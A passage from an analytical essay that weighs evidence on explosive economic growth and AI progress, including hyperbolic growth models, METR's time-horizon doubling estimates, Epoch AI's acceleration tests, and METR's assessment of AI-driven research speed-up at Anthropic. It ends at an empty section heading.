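Estimates of the next growth mode's speed and start date both rest on very few examples. If the industrial mode enlarged the economy by as much as hunting or farming did, its successor should have arrived by 1976 or 1996. Counting the growth another way gives 2067 or 2075. Hanson's other version, a sum of four exponentials, gives possible doubling times for the next mode from about two and a half weeks to four years.

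The preferred version has also done poorly since Hanson wrote it. World output was then doubling about every 15 years, and the doubling time should have been falling towards 6.3 years. Instead, by Roodman's figures, the next doubling took 19 years, from 2000 to 2019.

*Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (Garfinkel, 2020) argues that a single transition around the Industrial Revolution fits the evidence at least as well as a smooth hyperbola. Growth before then may have been too irregular to fit any simple curve, and Garfinkel thinks Kremer's model overstates how much of that growth came from new ideas.

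The AI researcher Paul Christiano defends continuous acceleration in a reply to Garfinkel. A model with three separate exponentials has about twice as many adjustable numbers as a model of continuous acceleration, so it should fit better even if it's wrong. Christiano adds that growth since 1500, the period with the best data, increased too gradually for three exponentials to fit well.

That argument is strong for the period since 1500, but a single slow transition would also produce acceleration in that period. Roodman's own test favours some kind of break in the nineteenth century, and he accepts that growth may speed up in episodes.

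Even if past growth rose in separate jumps, it could accelerate again. Karnofsky points out in *A Note on Historical Economic Growth* that if a new mode of growth emerged with industry, it's natural to ask whether a still faster one could follow. But without a smooth curve to extend to the 2040s, we have no reason to expect the next acceleration by any particular date. Two past jumps give at most a rough base rate.

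### How much of the ancient record is guesswork?

Garfinkel traced Kremer's population figures for the years between 10,000 BC and 400 BC to what seems to be a single speculative paragraph in an older book. Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, who compiled the figures, wrote that they hadn't "just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often." Estimates of ancient output are no more reliable, because researchers mostly derive them from population by assuming that nearly everyone lived close to subsistence.

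A modest error in a single population estimate can turn apparent acceleration into a slowdown. In Kremer's table, world population grows from 4 million in 10,000 BC to 170 million in AD 1 and 425 million in 1500, so average growth rises from 0.037% a year before AD 1 to 0.061% after it. But if the population in AD 1 was 255 million, one and a half times the table's figure, growth falls from 0.042% to 0.034%. Christiano accepts that errors of this size are plausible and that the period before 1500 provides little evidence of acceleration.

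Kremer replies that random errors should make the pattern harder to find. If the population estimate for one date is too low, growth after that date looks too fast, so small populations appear to grow quickly, which is the opposite of what the model predicts. Kremer also got similar results from three other sets of estimates. This is a reasonable answer to random error, but it is weaker if the historians who made the different estimates shared sources or assumptions.

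Roodman moved the data points to the tops and bottoms of their uncertainty ranges and tried several other data sets. According to Davidson, this changed the median date of explosive growth by less than five years. This offers limited reassurance, because growth was certainly much slower in ancient times than it is now, so a hyperbola fitted to almost any version of the data will keep accelerating. The poor data still leave doubt about whether a hyperbola was the right curve to fit, and Davidson accepts that growth may have been roughly constant from 5000 BC to 1600.

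### The missing acceleration

The most recent data are the best, and they fit the hyperbola badly. Roodman's model gives a median growth rate of 7% for 2020, about twice the average of the preceding twenty years.

Growth has slowed before and then recovered. It was slower between 200 BC and AD 1000 than in the previous thousand years. But the world economy grew only 1.7-fold during that slowdown, compared with 5.4-fold between 1970 and 2020. Growth in the richest countries has been steady for even longer, and American income per person has risen about fourteenfold since 1870 without accelerating. When Roodman fitted the model to French income per person, every figure after 1870 fell below the median prediction. A shortfall this long probably has a lasting cause.

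The fall in birth rates is a plausible reason why growth stopped accelerating around 1880. Davidson explains in *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* that if ideas keep getting harder to find, steady growth requires an exponentially growing population. Models that include both this difficulty and falling birth rates predict roughly what happened after 1880, and slower growth this century as population growth slows.

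A forecaster who doesn't trust any of these explanations can still correct for the slowdown. Davidson built a variant of Roodman's model that starts from the growth rate of recent decades. This moves the median date for 30% growth from 2043 to 2082, with an 80% range of 2035 to 2870. Most of the delay follows from the formula above, in which the wait is inversely proportional to the current growth rate.

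Davidson also tested how much the result depends on older data:

| Method and data | When growth reaches 30% a year |
|---|---|
| American income per person since 1870, extended as an exponential | Never |
| Roodman's model, world output since 10,000 BC | Median 2043 |
| Davidson's variant, starting from recent growth | Median 2082 |
| The same variant, with less weight on older data | Median about 2090 |
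| Roodman's model, data starting in 1300 | More likely than not by 2100 |
| Roodman's model, data starting in 1600 | No longer more likely than not by 2100 |

The last two rows differ only in whether the model includes three centuries of poorly measured growth in the late Middle Ages and the Renaissance. We should have little confidence in a forecast for the 2040s that depends on those centuries. If falling birth rates broke the loop, the older data come from an economy that no longer exists, and even the later dates are plausible only if there is some reason to think the loop will return.

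### Is steady growth a safer assumption?

Steady growth is also hard to project far into the future. In *This Can't Go On* (2021), Karnofsky calculates that if the world economy kept growing by 2% a year, in 8,200 years it would be about 3 × 10^70 times its present size. Our galaxy probably has fewer than 10^70 atoms, so each atom would have to support several economies the size of today's world economy. At 3% a year, the economy would reach that size in about 5,500 years.

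The present growth rate can't last even as long as people have farmed. It is also new, since growth was far below 1% a year for nearly all of history. Karnofsky concludes that we live in an unusual period, which could end in faster growth, stagnation or collapse. This is a good reason not to treat the growth of the past 150 years as normal.

The calculation has little bearing on this century, however. Growth of 2% a year would make the economy only about four times as large by 2100, far from any limit set by the number of atoms. The calculation also gives no reason to expect growth to accelerate before it declines.

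Economic theory doesn't favour steady growth either. In many models that try to explain technological progress, growth stays exponential only if some quantity has one exact value, and any small change makes growth fade or accelerate without limit. Davidson thinks the models that best explain the modern record are those where steady growth comes from a growing population. Since the United Nations projects that population growth will slow, Davidson's default forecast without advanced AI is that economic growth will gradually slow too.

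### Could AI restore the loop?

Davidson's case for explosive growth depends on AI substituting for population growth. If robots could do any job more cheaply than a person, firms could spend their profits on building more of them. More output would then lead to more AI workers, who would produce more ideas and so more output. This would restore the loop that Kremer described without requiring people to have more children.

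Davidson cites an estimate, based on eighty years of American data, that ideas have become much harder to find. It implies that doubling all the research ever done raises the level of technology by only about 25%. Suppose capital accounts for a third of output, a common textbook figure, and the number of workers is fixed. Doubling both capital and research then multiplies output by about 1.6, with capital contributing a factor of about 1.26 and research a factor of 1.25. Because output rises by less than the inputs, reinvestment alone can't sustain growth.

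If AI can do all the work, people can double the workforce along with every other input. That alone doubles output, and better technology raises it to 2.5 times its original level. There is then more than twice as much to reinvest, so the next doubling comes sooner. In this simple model, this feedback loop is strong enough to overcome the increasing difficulty of finding ideas.

*The Limits to Explosive Growth*, from the Foundation for American Innovation, calls such forecasts a trivial consequence of the models' assumptions. Once AI fully replaces labour, output depends only on things that people can make more of, and small differences in returns decide whether growth explodes or fades. These differences matter less than it may seem, because growth in the example above still accelerates as long as fixed inputs, such as land, account for less than about 32% of output. Land's share of a modern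 economy is well below that.

The assumption that AI replaces labour completely has a much larger effect. Many of the models require only an elasticity of substitution between capital and labour above 1, which means that enough capital, perhaps a very large amount, could replace any worker. Even so, Davidson thinks explosive growth would require AI to greatly speed up automation across a very wide range of work, including research and putting new technology into use. A few essential tasks that only people could do might still hold the whole economy back.

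Davidson gives at least a 30% chance that sufficiently advanced AI arrives in time for explosive growth this century, and at least a one-in-three chance that such growth follows if it does. Together these imply at least a 10% chance of explosive growth this century, though an appendix to Davidson's report puts it at about 30%. The growth record helps estimate only the one-in-three figure. The estimate of whether the AI arrives in time comes from surveys of AI researchers, estimates of the brain's computing power, and priors like those Davidson calculated for AGI. Someone sure that such AI will exist well before 2100 would therefore put the chance of explosive growth this century at a third or more, based on the same economic history.

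## How fast is AI improving, and how much does the answer depend on the years measured?

We can't predict from economic history when very capable AI will arrive. A more direct approach is to measure how fast AI systems' abilities are improving and extend the trend. Forecasters often use the time horizon for this, which is the length of the tasks, measured by how long they take skilled humans, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%.

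The best-known estimates come from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. Its latest report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), puts the horizon of the best public models at up to 27 hours and its doubling time at about 3.6 months. METR first estimated the doubling time in early 2025, at seven months. Both estimates mostly describe ability at software tasks.

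### How METR measures a time horizon

In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest, such as identifying which of four files is a shell script, take a person a few seconds. Writing a program that converts data from one format to another, given only some examples, takes about an hour. Making a tool for testing financial trades run thirty times faster takes eight hours.

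METR hired professionals with about five years' experience on average and timed them on most of the tasks. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, and researchers estimated the lengths of the 21 tasks without human times. AI agents then attempted each task about eight times, and METR marked each attempt as a success or a failure.

Success becomes less likely as tasks get longer. For each model, METR fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped:

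chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)^β).

Here t is the length of the task, and METR chooses h and β to match the model's results. When t equals h the chance is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. The other number, β, sets how steeply success falls with length. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), the 80% horizon is

h × (1/4)^(1/β).

If the 50% horizon is 12 hours, the 80% horizon is 3 hours when β is 1, but only about 1.2 hours when β is 0.6. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.

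An AI with a two-hour horizon succeeds on average about half the time at tasks that take people two hours, though it usually finishes them much faster than people do. Its chance of success varies from task to task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which has a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

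The last step is to plot each model's horizon against its release date on a logarithmic scale, where a straight line means a constant doubling time. The horizon rose from 2 seconds for OpenAI's GPT-2, from 2019, to 110 minutes for its o3 model, from April 2025. Over the whole period the doubling time was 207 days, with a 95% range of 166 to 240.

### The doubling time for different years

METR suspected early on that the trend had steepened. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) gives the doubling time as seven months, "possibly accelerating to every 4 months in 2024". In January 2026, METR enlarged its set of tasks and recalculated the trend from several starting years. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) has the results:

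| Models included | Doubling time, original 170 tasks | Doubling time, enlarged set of 228 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | 196 days | 196 days (with older estimates for models before 2023) |
| 2023 to 2025 | 165 days | 131 days |
| 2024 to 2025 | 109 days | 89 days |

Measuring from 2024 instead of 2019 roughly halves the doubling time of models' horizons. With the same 2024 start, using the enlarged set of tasks shortens the doubling time by about a fifth, because the horizon estimates for older models went down and those for recent models went up. The estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%.

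Rates for single years are less reliable because each year has only a handful of record-setting models. In August 2025, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt estimated in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that the doubling time was about 135 days for 2025 so far and 185 days for 2024. His 2024 figure is about six months, while METR's tentative estimate for that year is four months.

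The latest doubling time of 3.6 months is about 110 days, which is no faster than what METR had already found from 2024 onwards. METR measured the 27 hours on new, harder tasks, so it isn't comparable with the 5.3 hours METR reported in January for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. Going from 5.3 to 27 hours in a year would be 2.3 doublings, or one about every five months, but the change in tasks makes that growth rate unreliable.

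### From 27 hours to a working year

Suppose the milestone is a horizon of 2,000 hours, about one working year. Getting there from 27 hours takes log₂(2,000 ÷ 27), or 6.2 doublings. The table shows how long that would take from November 2026, and what happens if the starting level is lower:

| Horizon now | Doublings needed | Doubling every 7 months | Every 4 months | Every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
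| 27 hours | 6.2 | 43 months | 25 months | 22 months |
| 5.4 hours | 8.5 | 60 months | 34 months | 31 months |
| 1.5 hours | 10.4 | 73 months | 42 months | 37 months |

The first row runs from autumn 2028 to mid-2030. The lower starting levels are plausible because METR's human testers were new to the projects. Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers on a small set of METR's own programming tasks. A task that takes a contractor 27 hours might therefore take an experienced insider between 1.5 and 5.4 hours. The 80% horizon would also be roughly 5.4 hours if it were still about a fifth of the 50% horizon.

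Errors in the starting level matter less than errors in the rate, because halving the starting level adds only one more doubling. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, the true level would have to be nearly 60 times lower than 27 hours to cause as much delay as a return to a doubling time of seven months.

It's also unclear whether AI needs a 2,000-hour horizon to do a year's work. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, points out that very few tasks are a year long, because teams split big projects into smaller pieces. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), she considers the extreme possibility that agents able to do 80-hour tasks consistently could make progress on projects of any size. If the 80% horizon is 5.4 hours now, 80 hours is 3.9 doublings away, which would take 14 months at the fast rate and 27 at the slow one. That is a difference of 13 months, compared with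 29 for a 2,000-hour horizon. Cotra doubts that this would fully work, since splitting up a six-month project so cleanly might take two months.

### Testing for an acceleration

In April 2026, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested whether progress had really sped up. The researchers used four measures:

- the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that combines many benchmarks
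- the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon
- an index of mathematics benchmarks
- an index built from WeirdML V2, a test in which models write machine-learning code with only five attempts and no outside tools

They fitted eight kinds of curve to each. One was a straight line. Another was a pair of lines, one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and one for other models. A third allowed a single break at whatever date fitted best. The other five bent upwards by different amounts, and the steepest was a hyperbola like the one Roodman fitted to world output.

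A more flexible curve nearly always fits past data better, so Epoch AI judged the curves by their predictions. The researchers fitted each curve to the early data, checked its predictions for the following six months, added one more observation, and repeated this. On ECI, the time horizon and mathematics, the pair of lines predicted best. Reasoning models had a one-off jump in scores and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. Several of the upward-bending curves predicted almost as well, so the test can't determine the current growth rate.

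A single straight line fit the WeirdML V2 data best, with no sign of acceleration, perhaps because companies had not trained their models for such restricted conditions. The test could also easily have missed a change in the trend, because the index has only about a year of data from before reasoning models. The other three measures mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, and progress may not have sped up as much in other areas.

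Anyone who looks for a break after seeing the data is also likely to find one. If an analyst tests twenty possible break dates in a steady trend with random scatter, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the chance of finding at least one false break would be 64% if the tests were independent. Neighbouring dates share most of their data, so the true figure is lower, but still well above 5%. Kwa and colleagues report that o3 was above the long-run trend with a p-value of 0.006, but with twelve leading models in the study, the chance that at least one would be that far above the trend by chance is about 7%.

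Epoch AI's use of later data to test each curve protects against this well but not completely, because the researchers already knew that scores had been rising faster since reasoning models appeared when they chose to separate those models. The best evidence comes from models released after early 2025, when METR first suggested an acceleration. Greenblatt's 135 days for 2025 and the 3.6 months in METR's November 2026 report are both much faster than the old trend, and an accident in the 2024 data wouldn't explain either.

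The shape of the curve is harder to settle because different shapes fit the existing data. *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, fits several to the same horizons. The horizon reaches one month in September 2028 if the doubling time is constant, and in November 2027, ten months earlier, if it steadily shortens. For a horizon of 125 years, the dates are July 2032 and December 2029, a gap of two and a half years.

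### Is the fast period temporary?

Kokotajlo was wary of the faster rate because companies couldn't keep scaling up reinforcement learning so quickly. At first it used a small part of their computing power, so they could multiply it many times at little cost. Once it takes up much of their computing power, it can only grow as fast as the total does.

Companies can also improve results by letting a model do more computation on each task (inference), but that gets expensive. According to *Research acceleration* (2026), the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of coding agents a day in October, at list prices, 62% more than in September. If that monthly growth continued for another year, the figure would reach about $780,000 a day. Some of the increase probably comes from giving agents more tasks, but spending per task can't grow that fast for long either.

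A one-off gain can look like a lasting change in the growth rate if companies introduce it gradually. In two years, time horizons double 3.4 times at the old rate and 6.7 times at the new one, which makes them about nine times longer at the new rate. A single ninefold improvement, spread evenly over two years on top of growth at the old rate, would therefore produce the doubling time of 3.6 months that METR reports. Growth would then return to the old rate.

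If that were the whole explanation, we might have expected a slowdown by now. The November 2026 figures don't show a return to a seven-month doubling time, and OpenAI's internal version of ECI doesn't show a slowdown either. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that OpenAI's index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index since late 2024. By a rule of thumb that five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon, those rates would mean doubling times of 3.7 and 4.3 months. The two indices use different benchmarks, so the difference is weak evidence of further acceleration.

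Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the underlying rate of improvement has risen, because Anthropic's unreleased models have also improved faster. The record for public models alone could also fit a single jump at Anthropic's Claude Mythos, with no change in the underlying rate. If AI tools that speed up research are part of the cause, the faster rate is more likely to last.

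Cotra's forecasts show how much a few months of data can change expectations. In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast for the time horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours. The next month Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, with an estimated horizon of 12 hours, and by March Cotra guessed more than 100 hours. METR's November estimate of 27 hours is much closer to the January forecast, although the new tasks make this an imperfect test.

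The later data are decent evidence that the fast period was not already ending in 2026, but they are little help in predicting 2028. If the fast rate lasts one more year and then gives way to the old one, the horizon should reach 2,000 hours in about 32 months.

### How wide are the error bars?

The 95% range for Claude Opus 4.6 was 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had too few long tasks to test it properly, and had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks estimated to take eight hours or more.

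With so few long tasks, the estimate depends heavily on details that seem unimportant. When METR recalculated Opus 4.6's results as if it had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, including those it had failed, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Removing the failures on easy tasks made the fitted logistic curve steeper, which lowered the 50% horizon but nearly doubled the 80% horizon. Leaving out the tasks that METR had made public reduced the 50% horizon to about seven hours.

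*You're gonna need a bigger boat*, another LessWrong post, criticises METR's ranges for GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet for overlapping substantially, even though Sonnet came out 15 months later and was obviously better. The post accepts that the trend is still visible over several years.

The estimate of the doubling time is more reliable than the estimate of any one model's horizon, because errors tend to affect all the models together. If METR's tasks are unusually easy for their length, every model's horizon is too long by a similar factor, and the doubling time stays the same. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis with more realistic uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time never changed by more than 10%.

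An error that affects only the newest models would change the measured rate of progress. METR thinks it has probably overestimated the length of most of its longest tasks, which would make recent progress look too fast. ErnestScribbler suggests a bias that could have the opposite effect. If METR gave the harder tasks to stronger testers, it has recorded those tasks as too short, and progress has been faster than it looks. Neither error is likely to bring the recent doubling time back up to seven months. Even if the newest model's horizon were half METR's estimate, a doubling time of 89 days, measured between the endpoints of a two-year period, would rise only to about 101 days.

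### Do the tasks resemble real work?

In *Against the METR graph*, the writer Nathan Witkin argues that we can learn "almost nothing" from METR's results about whether AI will soon replace large numbers of workers. A computer scores all the tasks, which rules out much of the open-ended work that calls for judgement. None involves dealing with other agents, and very few include penalties for mistakes or limits on resources. Witkin also objects that the human testers were a small and biased sample.

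METR had acknowledged most of these differences, and Kwa and colleagues had tested whether they matter. They scored the longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether the situation changes while the agent is working. Models did worse on messier tasks than on cleaner tasks of the same length, but improved at a similar rate on both. METR has also found exponential trends in other fields, with very different horizons, although the data there are weaker.

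This is a good answer to the claim that the trend is an illusion, but it does little to address the claim that the horizons are too long. A computer could score even METR's messier tasks, and METR reports that performance drops substantially when people judge the work as a whole. The November report included tasks that call for more judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. Kinniment and colleagues do find that models are also improving on hard-to-score tasks. But choosing which evaluation to build takes something close to the research taste that a Superhuman AI Researcher would need, so a forecast for that milestone shouldn't rely on the software trend alone.

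The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus adds in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that success half the time is a low bar. The 80% horizon has doubled at almost the same rate as the 50% horizon, at least up to early 2025. We don't know how fast the 99% horizon has grown, because METR would need many more very short tasks to measure it.

### Is there a right scale for AI ability?

Gregory Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, raises the more basic objection that no measure of AI has steps of equal size, whereas one degree Celsius is the same amount of warming anywhere on the scale. Going from a one-hour to a two-hour horizon may be a bigger or smaller gain in ability than going from 1,000 hours to 2,000. Benchmarks can rank models, but in Lewis's view they can't show how fast AI is improving or whether progress is accelerating.

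Whether progress is "accelerating" depends on the scale. A horizon that doubles every seven months is a straight line on a logarithmic chart and a steepening curve on an ordinary one. But much of the forecasting doesn't require each step on the scale to represent the same amount of progress. If the milestone is a 2,000-hour horizon, changing the scale doesn't change the date on which models reach it. The pre-2024 trend also underpredicts later horizons, whatever the true size of each step.

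The objection still matters for extrapolation, because a forecaster has to choose the scale on which to expect a straight line. Cotra's point about splitting up long projects suggests that later doublings may be easier than earlier ones, so assuming a constant doubling time would underestimate progress. Lewis also warns that the acceleration in both ECI and time horizons could come from a shared measurement flaw, so the two shouldn't count as independent confirmation. This seems right, especially because both rely on the kinds of tasks that companies train for.

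### What happens on real work inside the labs?

Ramez Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* compares the benchmark trend with how well AI companies' own agents perform on tasks the companies give them. Naam estimates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Converting ECI scores into METR horizons gives task lengths 41 times as long as Google's and 33 times as long as OpenAI's. Naam concludes that the famous charts are badly misleading and that the gap is growing.

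The OpenAI figure is an adjusted one. Naam raised it to allow for researchers who give agents ambiguous or impossible tasks, and for faults in the agents' tools. OpenAI's own headline figures are for longer tasks:

| Human time needed | Success in March 2026 | Success in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

METR's formula can convert these success rates into rough time horizons. If typical tasks in the two groups take 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the October figures give a 50% horizon of about 2.2 hours and an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes. The 80% horizon matches Naam's adjusted number, but the match means little because an error of one percentage point in each October success rate could put that horizon anywhere from 9 to 25 minutes. The range is this wide because the calculation extends a curve from tasks of several hours down to tasks of a few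 minutes. Naam's figure is therefore believable as an order of magnitude. The Google figure comes from a chart of a single period, so it can't show whether the gap there is growing.

The growth rate depends heavily on the success rate used. By the same calculation, OpenAI's 50% horizon rose from about 51 minutes in March to 2.2 hours in October, a doubling every five months. The 80% horizon rose only from about 13 minutes to 16. So OpenAI's figures support Naam's claim that reliable performance is improving slowly, but they also show fast progress on tasks that agents complete about half the time.

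The variety of tasks may be one reason for the difference. OpenAI reports success rates of 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. If agents fail at some kinds of work however short the task, the average success rate will rarely reach 80%. Even on METR's own tasks, the 80% horizon is sensitive to how analysts treat such cases. METR's figure for what was probably Claude Opus 4.5 was 42 minutes. The LessWrong reanalysis of METR's trajectories got about 110 minutes for a task of average difficulty and 5 minutes for a task picked at random, according to a comment on *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*.

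Part of the gap between benchmarks and real work also comes from using different people's working times. METR's hours are how long a newcomer to the project would take, while OpenAI's estimates are for its own research work, where an experienced colleague may be much faster. At the 50% level, METR's 27 hours is about 12 times OpenAI's 2.2 hours, which is within the 5-to-18-fold difference that Kwa and colleagues found between contractors and maintainers. At the 80% level, Naam's 33-fold and 41-fold gaps are too large for differences in experience alone to explain.

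A forecaster who cares about reliable work inside a lab should therefore start much lower than 27 hours. Going from a 16-minute horizon to a 2,000-hour one takes 12.9 doublings. That would take almost four years if the horizon doubled every 3.6 months, seven and a half years if it doubled every seven months, and longer if the 80% horizon keeps growing as slowly as it did in 2026.

AI agents' ability may have grown faster than these figures imply. iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report, mentions OpenAI's warning that its staff may have given agents different tasks as the models improved. If researchers now give them harder tasks of the same length, success rates will have risen more slowly than the agents' ability.

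## Is AI already speeding up AI research?

If AI research tools have contributed to the recent fast progress in AI, that pace is more likely to last, because the tools should improve as the models do. The best evidence on whether they have contributed comes from Anthropic, which let outsiders examine its internal data.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR investigated whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, and how much of any acceleration was due to AI. METR worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October and published it on 5 November.

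Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models and records of its training compute, algorithmic efficiency, headcount, code output and spending on AI agents. METR also saw internal staff surveys and held about 15 interviews. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive. According to the Associated Press, METR takes no payment from AI companies, though they give it access to their models.

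The main measurement uses the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR found that the index has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. The result depends partly on unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three, code-named Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training between July and October. Anthropic had published a figure of 1.7 without the newest models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The 95% range also understates how much the estimate varies with the method, according to Thomas in *Claude aide Anthropic à développer ses prochains modèles*.

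Taking the other evidence into account too, most of the METR staff on the project now think that Anthropic is improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. They wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. They attribute most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, to AI, although they think other causes played a large part in late 2025. People still run the research, and the models mostly assist them.

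METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Anthropic's training runs may well have kept getting bigger, but steady growth in compute would explain only steady progress. METR also saw no clear obstacle to further gains over the next twelve months, but it has little confidence in that finding because its view of the possible obstacles changed several times during the assessment.

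Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic was entitled to redact non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), says the details are commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. That is a sensible reason, but it means readers must rely on METR for the 80% figure. METR acknowledges that the public has to trust its judgement more than is ideal, and that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

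### Twice as fast as what?

Progress can look twice as fast if the earlier period it is compared with was slow. METR thinks it may have overstated the acceleration, among other reasons, because Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually low.

Suppose the index rose by 15 points a year during the comparison period and has risen by 28.5 points a year since. The ratio is then 1.9, but it shrinks quickly if the normal rate was really higher:

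| Normal growth (points a year) | Growth now (points a year) | Apparent acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 28.5 | 1.9 times |
| 20 | 28.5 | 1.4 times |
| 25 | 28.5 | 1.1 times |

Current growth is the same in every row, so extending it gives the same forecast date whichever baseline is right. The baseline affects how much acceleration could be due to AI. The last row shows hardly any acceleration, so it gives little reason to expect AI's help to push growth higher.

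The baseline may be too low because it includes months before Anthropic had released a reasoning model. Epoch AI found faster progress among reasoning models, and Anthropic released its first one in February 2025, about a year into the nineteen-month comparison period. If growth doubled at that point, the average for the whole period would be about 1.37 times the earlier rate, and growth at 1.9 times that average would be only 1.3 times the rate for reasoning models. This is the lower of METR's two plausible alternatives. However, Anthropic's scores up to early 2026 lie close to a single straight line, which is hard to reconcile with a slow first year.

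The estimated acceleration also depends on when the fast period is assumed to start. In April 2026, Anthropic estimated the acceleration up to its Claude Mythos Preview model. With a break at Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, growth rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, or 1.9 times. With a break at Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, it rose from 15.7 to 67.4, or 4.3 times. Almost all of the difference comes from the later rate, which in the second estimate depends on two months and one unusually strong model. METR's estimate is more reliable because it covers a full year and several later models.

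### One company and one index

A company that is catching up with its rivals can improve faster than the field as a whole. Suppose the world's best models gain 15 points a year, and a company that starts 10 points behind catches up in one year. Its models gain 25 points, about 1.7 times the frontier rate, even though the frontier has not sped up.

Industry-wide averages can mislead in a similar way. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* gives revenue as an example. The combined revenue of the leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold annual rate in 2026. But OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold. As Anthropic's share rose, the total grew faster, even if neither company's own growth sped up.

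Catching up probably explains little of Anthropic's acceleration in 2026, since its models were already among the best by then. But METR assessed only one company. OpenAI's internal index has been rising about 1.2 times as fast as Epoch AI's public one. If the two indices were comparable, that would suggest a far smaller acceleration than at Anthropic.

The AECI also favours tasks with answers that a computer or a language model can grade. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Wu, 2026) separates "narrow" from "broad" capabilities because AI could get better at benchmarks for AI research without improving much at other valuable work. METR accepts that the focus on checkable tasks may have led it to overstate the acceleration. It also notes that the index has sometimes grown more slowly than the models' real-world effects, so it could have understated the acceleration instead.

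Robin Hanson doubts that the gains are broad. In *How Low-Dimensional Is Intelligence?*, he points out that the total wages of software engineers haven't noticeably risen, though he would expect them to if AI had made programmers much more productive. This is weak evidence about research inside an AI company, because most programmers don't work at the frontier of AI. Also, higher productivity raises total wages only if employers want enough extra software to outweigh the labour they save.

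### How much of the acceleration is due to AI?

The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano argue that rising spending and other inputs explain much of the gain. METR's finding about training compute addresses only part of this argument, because a company can also buy more computing power for experiments, hire more researchers or pay for more data, any of which could speed up progress without help from AI.

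A rough formula from Ryan Greenblatt shows how large the effect could be. If researchers' work counts for 55% of research input and computing power for 45%, the speed of research is proportional to

labour^0.55 × compute^0.45.

Tripling the computing power then makes research 1.6 times as fast, with the same staff. But computing power was also growing quickly before October 2025. Because ideas get harder to find, a lab needs growing inputs to keep a steady pace. Spending therefore explains an acceleration only if it began to grow faster than before. METR had data on several of these inputs and still attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Because of the redactions, nobody else can tell how METR weighed them.

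Hanson lists other explanations, including a one-time jump, companies optimising for the benchmarks, and a shift of computing power towards reinforcement learning. The shift towards reinforcement learning fits METR's view that other causes mattered in late 2025. The unreleased models are evidence against a one-time jump.

METR's 80% figure also implies a smaller effect of AI than "twice as fast" suggests. If the pace doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, the pace without that extra AI help would have been 1.2 times the original. AI therefore multiplied the pace by 2 ÷ 1.2, or about 1.7. The same calculation gives 2.1 for a threefold overall acceleration and 1.2 for a 1.3-fold one. Anthropic's staff already used AI during the comparison period, so the effect compared with having no AI at all should be somewhat larger.

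### How much faster do people work with AI?

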